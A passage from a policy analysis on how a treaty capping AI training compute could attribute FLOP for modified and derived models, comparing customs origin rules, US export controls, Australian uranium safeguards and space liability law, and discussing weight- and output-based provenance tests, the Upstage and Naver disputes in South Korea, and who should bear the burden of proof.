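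The agreement does not define "substantial". Members gave themselves three years to negotiate common rules and appear never to have finished. They disagreed, for example, over whether roasting gives coffee a new origin or whether it still belongs to the country that grew the beans. Governments meanwhile use their own tests. A WTO note reproduced in the NUS Centre for International Law's *Rules of Origin* (2016), course material from the National University of Singapore, lists three, and State B's modification fares differently under each:

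- **A change of tariff classification.** Flour and bread have different numbers in the customs schedule, so baking can give bread a new origin. If a treaty put models above and below 10^25 FLOP in different classes, State B's run would pass, because it moved the model from one class to the other.
- **A percentage of added value.** This is the closest relative of the European one-third rule, though customs services usually compare the added value with the finished product and not with the materials. State B's developer supplied 18 percent of the finished model's compute. Adding a third to a base model amounts to 25 percent of the finished one, so the run would fall short of an equivalent line.
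- **A specified operation.** A treaty might list continued pre-training as sufficient and a small add-on like Tenet's as insufficient. The result would then depend on the method State B's developer used.

Whichever test a government uses, the whole product gets one origin. This would produce an odd result in a ledger that set the line at a third of the base compute. If State B's developer stopped just short of the line, the finished model would still belong to State A, and State A would be over the cap because the modification was too small to change the model's origin. Customs origin therefore works like a releasing-state rule below the line and a whole-history rule above it.

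Origin also depends on where a good is made, and the agreement bars governments from discriminating between other members based on who owns the manufacturer. Under these rules, the UAE firm that rented chips in Malaysia would have made a Malaysian model, so Malaysia would be responsible for the added compute, which the host-reports, home-pays rule assigns to the UAE.

Companies do most of the paperwork. An importer declares the goods' origin and keeps the supporting documents, and the importing country's customs service accepts or rejects the claim. An exporter or importer can also ask for a ruling before trade begins. The government must answer within 150 days, and the ruling holds for three years if the facts stay the same. An independent tribunal can review the decision, and officials must protect confidential information.

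A compute treaty could offer modifiers a similar ruling on whether a planned run counts, and original developers could disclose their FLOP totals in confidence. The deadline for a ruling would have to be much shorter than 150 days, which is two and a half times as long as Harvey says it spent training Tenet. The WTO agreement also called for a list of minimal operations that never confer origin by themselves. For models, such a list could start with converting weights to another file format, which would exclude 28,531 of the Qwen derivatives.

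Governments can enforce origin rules because goods have to go through customs, where officers can hold a container until its papers are in order. A government that thinks another is misapplying its origin rules can bring a WTO dispute. Model weights don't go through customs. State B's developer downloads the base model without declaring it to anyone, and a foreign customer who downloads the modified version pays no duty and has little reason to ask where it was trained. A treaty would have to put the check at the data centre, where inspectors can at least find the chips.

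### Export control: a minimum share of American content

Under American export law, the first country can keep its authority over a component after a foreign factory has built it into something else. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers these rules. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover American items anywhere in the world, and foreign-made items that contain more than a minimum share of controlled American content:

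share = value of controlled US content / value of the finished item × 100

A foreign company can generally send an item to most countries without coming under the American rules if controlled American content makes up 25 percent or less of the item's value. For a few destinations, such as Iran and Cuba, the limit is 10 percent. Content counts as controlled only if sending it to the same destination would require an American licence, so the same machine can fall under the rules when sent to China but not when sent to Brazil.

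Suppose State A used this rule with FLOP in place of money. Its developer's training accounts for 82 percent of the modified model's compute, so the model would stay under State A's control. State A could require a licence before State B's developer sent the model to a third country. State B's developer could escape the rule only by adding enough compute to dilute State A's share:

added compute needed = base compute × (1/limit − 1)

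At a 25 percent limit, State A's re-export control ends once State B adds three times the base compute, or 2.7×10^25 FLOP. At 10 percent, the threshold is nine times the base compute. If State B adds between one-third and three times the base compute, it would be the model's origin under a customs-style test while State A still controlled its re-export under the 25 percent limit. The table applies both tests to the example and to three American models built on Chinese ones, using the earlier estimates.

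| Modified model | Base model's share of total compute | New origin at the one-third line? | Original state keeps control at 25 percent? | At 10 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State B's model | 82% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tenet | About 96% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Composer 2 | About 25% | Yes | Borderline | Yes |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | Yes | No | Yes |

FLOP suit this calculation better than prices do. BIS normally values American content at what the foreign manufacturer paid for it, which is nothing for a free download. If there is no market price, a company may use another reliable method, such as the cost of production. The value of foreign software includes an estimate of all its future sales, so a higher sales forecast lowers the American share. Controlled code worth $10 million is 33 percent of a program with expected sales of $30 million, but 20 percent if the company expects $50 million.

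The rules set no minimum American content for some sensitive items. For example, they cover foreign encryption technology that incorporates any amount of controlled American encryption technology. This goes slightly further than the earlier suggestion that a compute exemption should shrink as the base model nears the cap.

Distillation resembles the situation covered by a different American rule, under which a foreign-made chip may contain nothing American and still come under US control if the factory's essential equipment is a "direct product" of specified American technology. A distilled model similarly contains none of its teacher's weights, although its developer needed the teacher to make it. In the percentage calculation, BIS leaves out technology that a company used only to design or produce an item, much as the European Annex leaves the teacher's training compute out of the student's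 total. Drafters who wanted to count the teacher would therefore need a separate rule, as the Americans did.

The company that re-exports the product does the calculation and keeps the records. For technology, but not goods or software, it must also send BIS a one-time report and wait thirty days before relying on the exemption. BIS can punish foreign companies by restricting their access to American goods, which many of them need. If State A were a small country without that leverage, State B's developer could probably ignore State A's licensing rule. The rule also gives the first state power over later transfers without making it responsible for what the foreign company does, so State A's ledger entry would stay at 9×10^24.

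The comparison mostly stops applying to open-weight models once they are released, because the regulations do not cover unclassified software that a developer has published without restrictions on passing it on. Posting software on a public website counts as publication. The exclusion applies whatever share of a later product the software makes up.

Some encryption software, however, remains under control after publication, as do files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun or its frame. A government can therefore claim legal authority over a file that anyone can download. It could use that authority against a company that openly sells a modified version, but it couldn't recover the copies people have already downloaded.

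### Nuclear material: conditions that follow the uranium

Uranium often passes through several countries on its way to a reactor. *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, gives the example of a Japanese utility that buys Australian uranium. Plants in Canada convert it to a gas, plants in France enrich it, a factory in Japan makes it into fuel, and a British plant reprocesses it after use. Operators mix it with uranium from other suppliers, and nobody can separate it by origin afterwards. To keep its uranium out of weapons, Australia therefore tracks the quantity rather than the particular atoms.

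Under proportionality, one of Australia's two accounting principles for its uranium, if an operator mixes Australian uranium with other uranium and processes it, the same proportion of the output counts as Australian. Suppose an enrichment plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, 30 of them Australian, and produces 10 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for reactors and 90 tonnes of depleted uranium. Australia's conditions then apply to 3 tonnes of the enriched uranium and 27 tonnes of the depleted uranium.

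Equivalence lets the operator designate any 3 of the 10 enriched tonnes as Australian, but the operator cannot substitute lower-quality material, such as depleted uranium. In *Equivalence and Proportionality*, an Australian Senate committee compared the system to a bank, where depositors expect the right balance and not the same notes and coins.

At the end of 2000, Australia was tracking 93,638 tonnes of Australian-obligated nuclear material (AONM) abroad, according to DFAT's *AONM Overseas*. Just over half, 47,787 tonnes, was depleted uranium, and another 7,073 tonnes was low-enriched uranium. About 57 tonnes was plutonium, which Australia tracks even though it forms from uranium in reactors and is not mined.

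Proportionality would put 82 percent of the compute for State B's model under State A's conditions and leave 18 percent to State B. The rule works equally well for chains and mergers. In the earlier chain of three equal runs, each state's share is a third. In the model that State D's developer merged from State B's and State C's versions, State A's share is 69 percent, and State B and State C have about 15 percent each. An inspector could use these shares to identify which governments should hold records, but not to determine whether a model is over the cap, since that depends on the total.

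The conditions themselves may be more useful to drafters than the arithmetic. Australia sells uranium only to countries that have signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with it. Under ASNO's *Australia's Uranium Export policy*, published by the Australian Safeguards and Non-proliferation Office, partners need Australia's consent before they do any of the following:

- transfer the material to a third country
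- enrich it beyond 20 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction
- reprocess it after use

A compute agreement could include a condition modelled on the enrichment limit. State A would let its developer hand over the model only if State B promised that nobody under its jurisdiction would train it past 10^25 FLOP without State A's consent. State B's developer could then add 10^24 FLOP freely but would need consent to add 2×10^24. If State B allowed the larger run without consent, it would break its promise to State A as well as the general cap.

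Plant operators and national authorities record the material, and ASNO's *Bilateral Safeguards* describes how the Australian office checks their records. In 2021 the office approved 40 shipments of uranium concentrate, in about two days each, and the receiving authorities confirmed every one. The office concluded from its partners' reports that all the material abroad was still in peaceful use. DFAT's *Australia's Uranium Export Policies* lists 25 agreements covering 43 countries and Taiwan. Taiwan's inclusion supports the suggestion that a compute treaty could cover the island through a separate arrangement.

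The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also inspects nuclear sites, but ASNO notes that it verifies and reports but does not enforce. Partner governments do that. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulation *Restrictions on the use of Australian-obligated source material* bars American companies from using the Australian material for military purposes, as a 2010 agreement between the two governments requires. An American company that did so would be breaking American law, and Australia would not have to pursue it abroad. If a partner government breaks the conditions, Australia's agreements provide for removing the material.

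Critics doubt that the system proves as much as Australia claims. Leaver (2009), in *Nuclear Safeguards*, noted that Canada had supplied two reactors to China and then, in his view, gutted its own safeguards policy there in 2002. He asked why anyone should expect Australia's safeguards to be more than a formality, given that the IAEA inspects only some sites in countries with nuclear weapons. A related worry is that Australian atoms may enter a weapons programme while an equal amount of other uranium stays on the civilian books. DFAT's *Safeguards on Australian Uranium Exports* replies that this worry is unrealistic because one uranium atom is the same as any other. That is fair as far as the atoms go, but civilian imports could still free a country's own uranium for military use.

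Copying is the bigger difficulty for a compute ledger. Thirty tonnes of Australian uranium remain thirty tonnes however many plants handle them, so auditors can check that the accounts balance. But if ten companies modify State A's model, State A's conditions attach to the same 9×10^24 FLOP ten times. This is the double counting that a whole-history rule causes. The total could grow without limit, and nobody could use it to tell whether a copy was missing.

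Equivalence has no obvious counterpart for AI models either. An operator can exchange one tonne of natural uranium for another, but a model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP on legal documents is not interchangeable with one trained with the same compute on chemistry papers.

Australian officials know where each shipment is going and can refuse to approve it, but a developer that publishes weights makes them available in every country at once, including those that have promised nothing. Conditions like Australia's could work for private transfers of weights. Once weights are published, such conditions could bind only countries that had joined the treaty in advance.

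Australia's way of funding its uranium tracking would carry over more easily. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) charges uranium producers for the cost of this work, including the future cost of tracking material already sold. ASNO's *Cost Recovery Implementation Statement* puts the amount it now tracks at 238,741 tonnes, about five times the amount when the charge began. A treaty could similarly require developers to pay a fee when they publish large models, to fund the agency that keeps the ledger.

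### Satellites: the launching state stays liable

A state that launches a satellite remains liable for the damage it causes, even if its owner sells it in orbit. The *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*, which came into force in 1972, places liability on the "launching State", defined as a state that launches an object or procures its launch, or one whose territory or facility the launch uses. The definition does not mention ownership. If a satellite is launched from French Guiana and its French owner later sells it to a Brazilian company, France remains a launching state, and Brazil does not become one merely because of the sale.

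A launching state is absolutely liable for damage its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the victim's government doesn't have to prove carelessness. In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million. For damage to another satellite in space, a launching state is liable only if the damage was its fault or the fault of people for whom it is responsible.

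If publishing weights counted as a launch, State A would be liable for harm from every later version of the model. If State B's modified model caused an explosion at a factory in State C, State A would have to compensate State C even if it hadn't known about the modification. Under the rule on aid or assistance, that lack of knowledge would protect State A. The Convention's defence for ground damage wouldn't help State A either. According to the scholar W. F. Foster, quoted in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, a launching state can escape absolute liability by showing that the claimant state, or someone it represents, caused the damage through gross negligence or on purpose. Here State C did neither, and State A can't use State B's carelessness as a defence against State C.

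Drafters could instead treat each training run as its own launch. State B would then be the launching state for the modified model, since its developer ordered the run and the chips were on its territory. In the Malaysian case, Malaysia would be liable because the run took place there, and the UAE could be liable if it procured the run. The Convention offers little guidance on whether retraining resembles a sale or a new launch, because it defines the launching state by the original launch, regardless of what anyone does to the object afterwards.

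A separate convention, in force since 1976, requires the launching state to register the object and send the details to the United Nations. Governments bring claims against each other, first through diplomacy and then, if that fails, before a claims commission. The commission's decision is binding only if both governments have agreed that it will be, so a victim may have to rely on political pressure to collect compensation.

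A government can accept open-ended liability for a satellite partly because it can manage the risk. It licenses the launch of one known object, can require the operator to insure it, and, before a sale, can ask the buyer's government to promise repayment. State A could do some of this when weights are handed over privately, but not after they are published. A satellite's operator may also be able to steer it into the atmosphere at the end of its life, but nobody can dispose of every copy of a published model.

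Space law also separates liability for damage from responsibility for conduct. After the sale to Brazil, France would still be liable as a launching state, while the Outer Space Treaty would make Brazil responsible for its company's activities in space. *Outer Space Liability for Damages*, an encyclopedia article, notes that the treaty leaves unclear how the two relate. Drafters of a compute treaty could make the split explicit. State B would answer for any run that broke the cap, and State A might contribute to a compensation fund for harm done by models its developers had published.

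Such a fund would not enforce the cap. The Convention defines damage as death, injury or other harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. State B's model causes none of these merely by reaching 1.1×10^25 FLOP, so State A would owe nothing until the model caused such damage.

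## Proving where a model came from and how much was added

A file of model weights has no reliable label of origin, because anyone can rename the model and delete its licence. A ledger entry for State B's model needs four facts: that its developer started from State A's model, that training that model used 9×10^24 FLOP, that the new training used 2×10^24 FLOP, and that the chips for the new training were in State B. The host state can confirm the location by visiting the data centre. The other three facts each need a different kind of evidence.

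### Comparing the weights

Before training starts, a developer fills a neural network with random numbers. Training adjusts them gradually, so if someone continues training published weights, the resulting model keeps traces of the random numbers the original model started with. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for those traces.

It relies on hidden units, the thousands of small components in each layer that respond to patterns in the text. Their order is arbitrary. A developer could shuffle a layer's units, together with their connections, and the model would give the same answers. Two models trained separately therefore have no reason to put similar units in the same positions, but a fine-tuned model inherits its base's order. For two models of the same design, the test works like this:

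1. In each layer, compare the weights of every unit in one model with those of every unit in the other.
2. Find the one-to-one pairing of units that gives the greatest overall similarity.
3. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order, with unit 1 paired to unit 1, unit 2 to unit 2, and so on.
4. Convert the result into a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would match at least this well by chance, and combine the p-values of all the layers.

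Zhu and colleagues ran the test on 21 models that share the design of Meta's Llama 7B and whose family histories are public. These make 210 pairs, of which 69 are related. The test found all 69, with p-values too small for a computer's standard number format. For the unrelated pairs, the p-values were spread out as chance predicts, so the false-positive rate equals the cutoff the tester picks. A cutoff of 5 percent would wrongly link about one unrelated pair in twenty. An agency could have set the cutoff at one in a billion and still caught all 69 related pairs.

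Similar training did not produce a false match either. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starts and compared them at four stages with four versions of the test. One of the sixteen p-values fell below 5 percent, at 0.027, about what chance would produce, and none came near one in a billion.

Heavy retraining weakens the traces less than one might expect. Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2, was trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5 percent of the number used for Llama 2 itself, and the test still linked the two models. That share is above the European one-third threshold and far above State B's 22 percent. Cursor added about three times the base model's compute to make Composer 2, and whether the traces would survive that much retraining is an open question.

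A developer can hide a model's origin from the simple version of the test by shuffling the hidden units before publication. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version, which feeds text to both models, records two separate signals from each unit, pairs the units once on each signal, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so it no longer helps. The test still found the link after they replaced part of a layer with a block twice as wide and retrained it from scratch. They tried this on each of the model's 32 layers, but only one at a time, and describe it as a "somewhat strong" adversary. The second version has no mathematical guarantee, and a developer with a government's help could mount a stronger attack.

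The test also doesn't provide all the information a ledger needs. A match doesn't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third, so inspectors would need release dates and saved copies too. The test doesn't measure how much training separates the two models. It classifies a distilled model as unrelated to its teacher, which is at least consistent with the European Annex's decision to leave out the teacher's training. Inspectors need both sets of weights, which developers who modify models don't always publish.

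### Comparing the answers

If a company only sells access to its model, an outsider can still ask it questions. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) observe in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* that a fine-tuned model usually continues to answer like its parent. They send both models the same random prompts, chosen so that the next word is hard to guess, and count how often the first tokens of their answers match.

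A raw agreement score means little because unrelated models also agree sometimes. The tester therefore runs the same prompts on control models known not to be the parent. The tester concludes that the model is derived from the suspected parent only if it agrees with that parent more than with every control, by a margin larger than chance would explain after correcting for multiple comparisons.

On more than 600 public models, with 3,000 prompts each, 90 to 95 percent of the links the tester reported between parent models and their descendants were real (its precision), and it found 80 to 90 percent of the real links (its recall). When the tester checked a named suspect instead of searching for the parent, precision rose to nearly 100 percent and recall stayed about the same. A state that already suspects a particular base model is in that easier position.

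These figures would probably be worse in a real inspection. The largest models tested had 4 billion parameters, hundreds of times fewer than K3. Precision also depends on how common undeclared descendants are. Suppose an agency screens 1,000 models, 50 of them undeclared descendants, with a test that catches 85 percent of descendants and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would flag about 43 descendants and 48 other models. Precision depends on the choice of controls too, and fell below 10 percent with only four picked at random from a varied collection.

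Heavy retraining weakens this method more than it weakens the comparison of weights, because retraining is usually meant to change the answers. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama's answers were further from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models were, even though CodeLlama descends from Llama 2. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that extensive modification can hide a link, and they assume that nobody is trying to hide one. A developer who knew of the test could add noise to the answers.

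A model that was merged from others, or modified by several parties in turn, has several relatives, and a test that identifies only the closest would miss the rest. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that returns a list of likely relatives. In trials with two real relatives among 50 candidates and a tolerated error of 5 percent, the list included both 96 percent of the time and averaged 2.1 names. But no method can identify a base model that isn't among the candidates. If State A's developer privately gave its weights to a company in State B, outsiders would have nothing to compare the modified model with.

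### The dispute over South Korea's national models

South Korean developers usually build on foreign models. *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (Lee, 2026) reports that Korean developers published 1,845 models on Hugging Face between January and August, 49.3 percent of them built on Chinese models and 35.9 percent on American ones. The government's programme for national models forbids this by requiring its teams to train "from scratch". At the turn of the year, two of the five teams were accused of using Chinese weights.

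The Korean start-up Upstage published its model, Solar Open 100B, on 30 December 2025. Within two days the head of Sionic AI, another Korean company, claimed that Upstage had copied and fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. According to the Dong-Ilbo's *위기에 더욱 빛난 ‘업스테이지’, 표절 의혹의 전말과 시사점에 대하여* (2026), his evidence was a comparison of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range. He found a cosine similarity of 0.989, whereas he expected about 0.38 between independent models.

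The comparison was faulty because cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and LayerNorm parameters start near 1 and stay there. The lists (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9), for example, have unrelated patterns but a cosine similarity of 0.99. Their Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's average first, is 0. Upstage showed that other, unrelated models also reach 99 percent cosine similarity, and that Solar and GLM have a Pearson correlation close to zero. The disputed parameters made up about 0.0004 percent of the model, and a test like Zhu and colleagues' would have used much more of it.

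On 2 January Upstage also showed its training records to about 70 people from industry and government. The records included saved copies of the model from different stages and a graph of its loss during training. Such a graph helps show whether a model was trained from scratch, because a network with random weights gives almost equal probability to every token in its vocabulary. With Solar's vocabulary of roughly 196,000 tokens, the loss should begin near 12.2, the natural logarithm of that number, while a run that continues from trained weights begins far lower.

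Park's *업스테이지 ‘중국AI 표절’ 시비 일단락… 배경훈 “성장통”* reports that the accuser apologised the next day. Before apologising, he had withdrawn his report but maintained that Upstage had reused most of GLM's training code, according to the Asia Business Daily's *업스테이지, 中 모델 표절 논란에 정면반박…"처음부터 설계"*. Even if he was right, the reuse would not be recorded in a ledger, because code carries no inherited compute.

Naver Cloud's model used a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to turn images into signals the rest of the model could process. Naver had probably declared this, since it said it had disclosed the choice in a technical report, according to KBS World's *Naver Defends Move to Use Chinese Open Source in Multimodal AI Model*. The ministry still dropped Naver from the programme. In The Korea Herald's *Korea’s sovereign AI push stumbles over ‘from scratch’ rule*, officials insisted that developers must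 reset weights and train them from the beginning. Naver replied that it had built the core of the model itself and could replace the encoder at any time.

According to Min (2026), in *어디까지 ‘독자 AI’로 인정할까… 기술 자립성 논란 확산*, the programme's rules required developers to carry out the whole process but didn't specify how much of a model had to come from their own training. This left it unclear how to treat a model with one borrowed part. A compute treaty can be more exact. Under the European Annex's rule on inherited weights, Naver's total would include the compute used to train the encoder but not the compute used to train the rest of Qwen. Zhu and colleagues' method can help here because it tests parts of a model separately. They used it to identify which layers of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B went into the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

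### How much compute is in the base

Once inspectors know the base model, they need to know how much compute, in FLOP, was used to train it. They can count an open-weight model's parameters from the file, but the file doesn't show how many tokens the developer trained it on. Scher and colleagues say that, for lack of public data, confident compute estimates exist for only some well-known models. When a developer publishes its token count, outsiders can estimate training compute well. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10^24 FLOP, and the separate estimates for its base model and its reasoning stage add up to 3.9×10^24.

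The European Commission expects providers to document their method and assumptions, but its 30 percent margin still makes a large difference to State A and State B:

| | Reported | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base compute (FLOP) | 9×10^24 | 6.3×10^24 | 11.7×10^24 |
| Added compute (FLOP) | 2×10^24 | 1.4×10^24 | 2.6×10^24 |
| Added compute ÷ base compute | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Total (FLOP) | 11×10^24 | 7.7×10^24 | 14.3×10^24 |

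The lowest ratio is the smallest addition divided by the largest base, 1.4/11.7, or about 0.12. The highest is the largest addition divided by the smallest base, 2.6/6.3, or about 0.41. This range includes one third, so State B's developer could be on either side of the European line even if both companies report in good faith. The range for the total also includes the cap of 10^25.

The two errors are unlikely to both be near their extremes. If they are independent and every value within each margin is equally likely, the true ratio exceeds one third only about 6 percent of the time, but the true total is under the cap about 31 percent of the time. An error that both developers make, such as leaving out the same kind of work, cancels in the ratio but not in the total. State B's reported total is only a tenth above the cap, so the margin would have to shrink to about 9 percent before anyone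 could be sure that the model was over it. A margin of 20 percent would be enough to be sure that the ratio was no more than one third.

A nine percent margin is hard for an outsider to meet. The Commission's examples assume that chips achieve 50 percent of their theoretical peak speed. If the real figure was 35 percent, an estimate based on 50 percent uses up the Commission's entire 30 percent margin. Developers have logs of how their chips performed, so a treaty could require a tighter margin from original developers at publication than the Commission does now, and reserve the 30 percent margin for models whose developers never kept records.

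### Measuring the added run

Added compute is easier to check than ancestry because the run takes place in a building that inspectors can enter. If State B's run takes sixty days on 390 chips, each with a peak speed of 2×10^15 operations per second, the declared 2×10^24 FLOP implies 50 percent utilisation, meaning that the chips averaged half their peak speed. Even if the developer lied about utilisation, the chips could not have performed more than about 4×10^24 FLOP in that time. Inspectors can therefore calculate an upper limit from only the number of chips, their type and the dates. They cannot do the same for ancestry, because a base model with a hidden history could have been trained with any amount of compute.

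Several kinds of evidence could narrow the range. The data-centre operator's bills show who rented the chips and for how long. Electricity use shows whether the chips were busy, and job logs show how heavily they were used. Copies of the model saved during the run show whether it was changing at a plausible rate. Scher and colleagues propose locating chips through supply-chain tracking, power monitoring, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. They call verification practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. That argument is weaker for modifications such as State B's, which needs only a few hundred.

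Chip records don't show what the chips were computing. Scher and colleagues would have monitors first establish whether chips are training a model or serving one to customers. This is harder to tell during reinforcement learning, because a model generating attempts at a task looks much like a model answering customers. If a developer disguised the generation stage as ordinary service, inspectors might count only the compute used for weight updates. They could guard against this by counting all the chips in a cluster that has trained anything, unless the operator can show which ones were serving customers.

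The other difficulty is timing. Inspectors have to collect evidence about a run while it happens, because chips keep no lasting record of their work. Evidence of the model's descent doesn't exist until the run is over, but if the developer publishes the weights, anyone can test them years later.

Inspectors could record a fingerprint of the base model when the run starts. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that a computer calculates from a file, and any change to the file produces a different number. If the hash matches that of State A's published weights, the inspectors know for certain which base model was used, without learning any secrets. A mismatch proves less, because the developer may have altered the base slightly to avoid recognition. In that case, the inspectors could ask to compare the weights inside the data centre, using a copy saved on the first day, before retraining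 had made the model's origin harder to detect.

### Who has to prove it

In international courts, the state that alleges a fact normally has to prove it. For added compute, this rule would often protect the state at fault. If State C suspected that State B's developer had retrained State A's model and kept the result private, State C would have no weights to test and no access to the data centre. The International Court of Justice faced a similar problem in the Corfu Channel case. It allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence because Albania had exclusive control of the territory, but it did not shift the burden of proof to Albania.

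The opposite rule would require every modifier to prove its innocence. Upstage did so in a few days, but it had good records and a strong incentive, since it wanted to stay in a government programme. It also had to show outsiders data that companies seldom publish. An honest small developer with poor records could fail to prove its case, and a rival could force it to disclose its records with an accusation as weak as the one about LayerNorm.

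The effective cap depends on who bears the burden of proof. With a 30 percent margin, an accuser who had to prove a breach could succeed only against models reported above 1.43×10^25 FLOP, because the true figure for anything lower might be under 10^25. A modifier that had to prove compliance could do so only below 7.7×10^24. State B's model would not be found in breach under the first rule, while even State A's unmodified model could not be shown to comply under the second. With a 10 percent margin, the two figures would be about 1.11×10^25 and 9.1×10^24, and the burden of proof would matter much less.

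A fairer arrangement gives each party the burden for the facts it is best placed to record, and a default that is worse than honest reporting:

| Fact | Who should supply the proof | What the ledger assumes if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Which base model | The modifier, by declaring it before the run | The base that a weight test identifies |
| Base compute | The original developer, through the releasing state | The highest plausible estimate, or the cap if nobody can make one |
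| Added compute | The data-centre operator, through the host state | Every chip running at peak speed for the whole period |

A state that disputed a declared base would first have to show a match, using a cutoff fixed in advance and a method that the treaty's agency had tested on unrelated models. The testing requirement alone would have stopped the case against Upstage, since unrelated models reach the same LayerNorm score. Once the accuser had shown a match, the modifier would have to give its logs and saved copies in confidence to the agency's inspectors, not to its competitors. If the weights were private, the accuser could request an inspection on weaker evidence, such as a high rate of matching answers, and the agency could draw its own conclusion if the modifying state refused.
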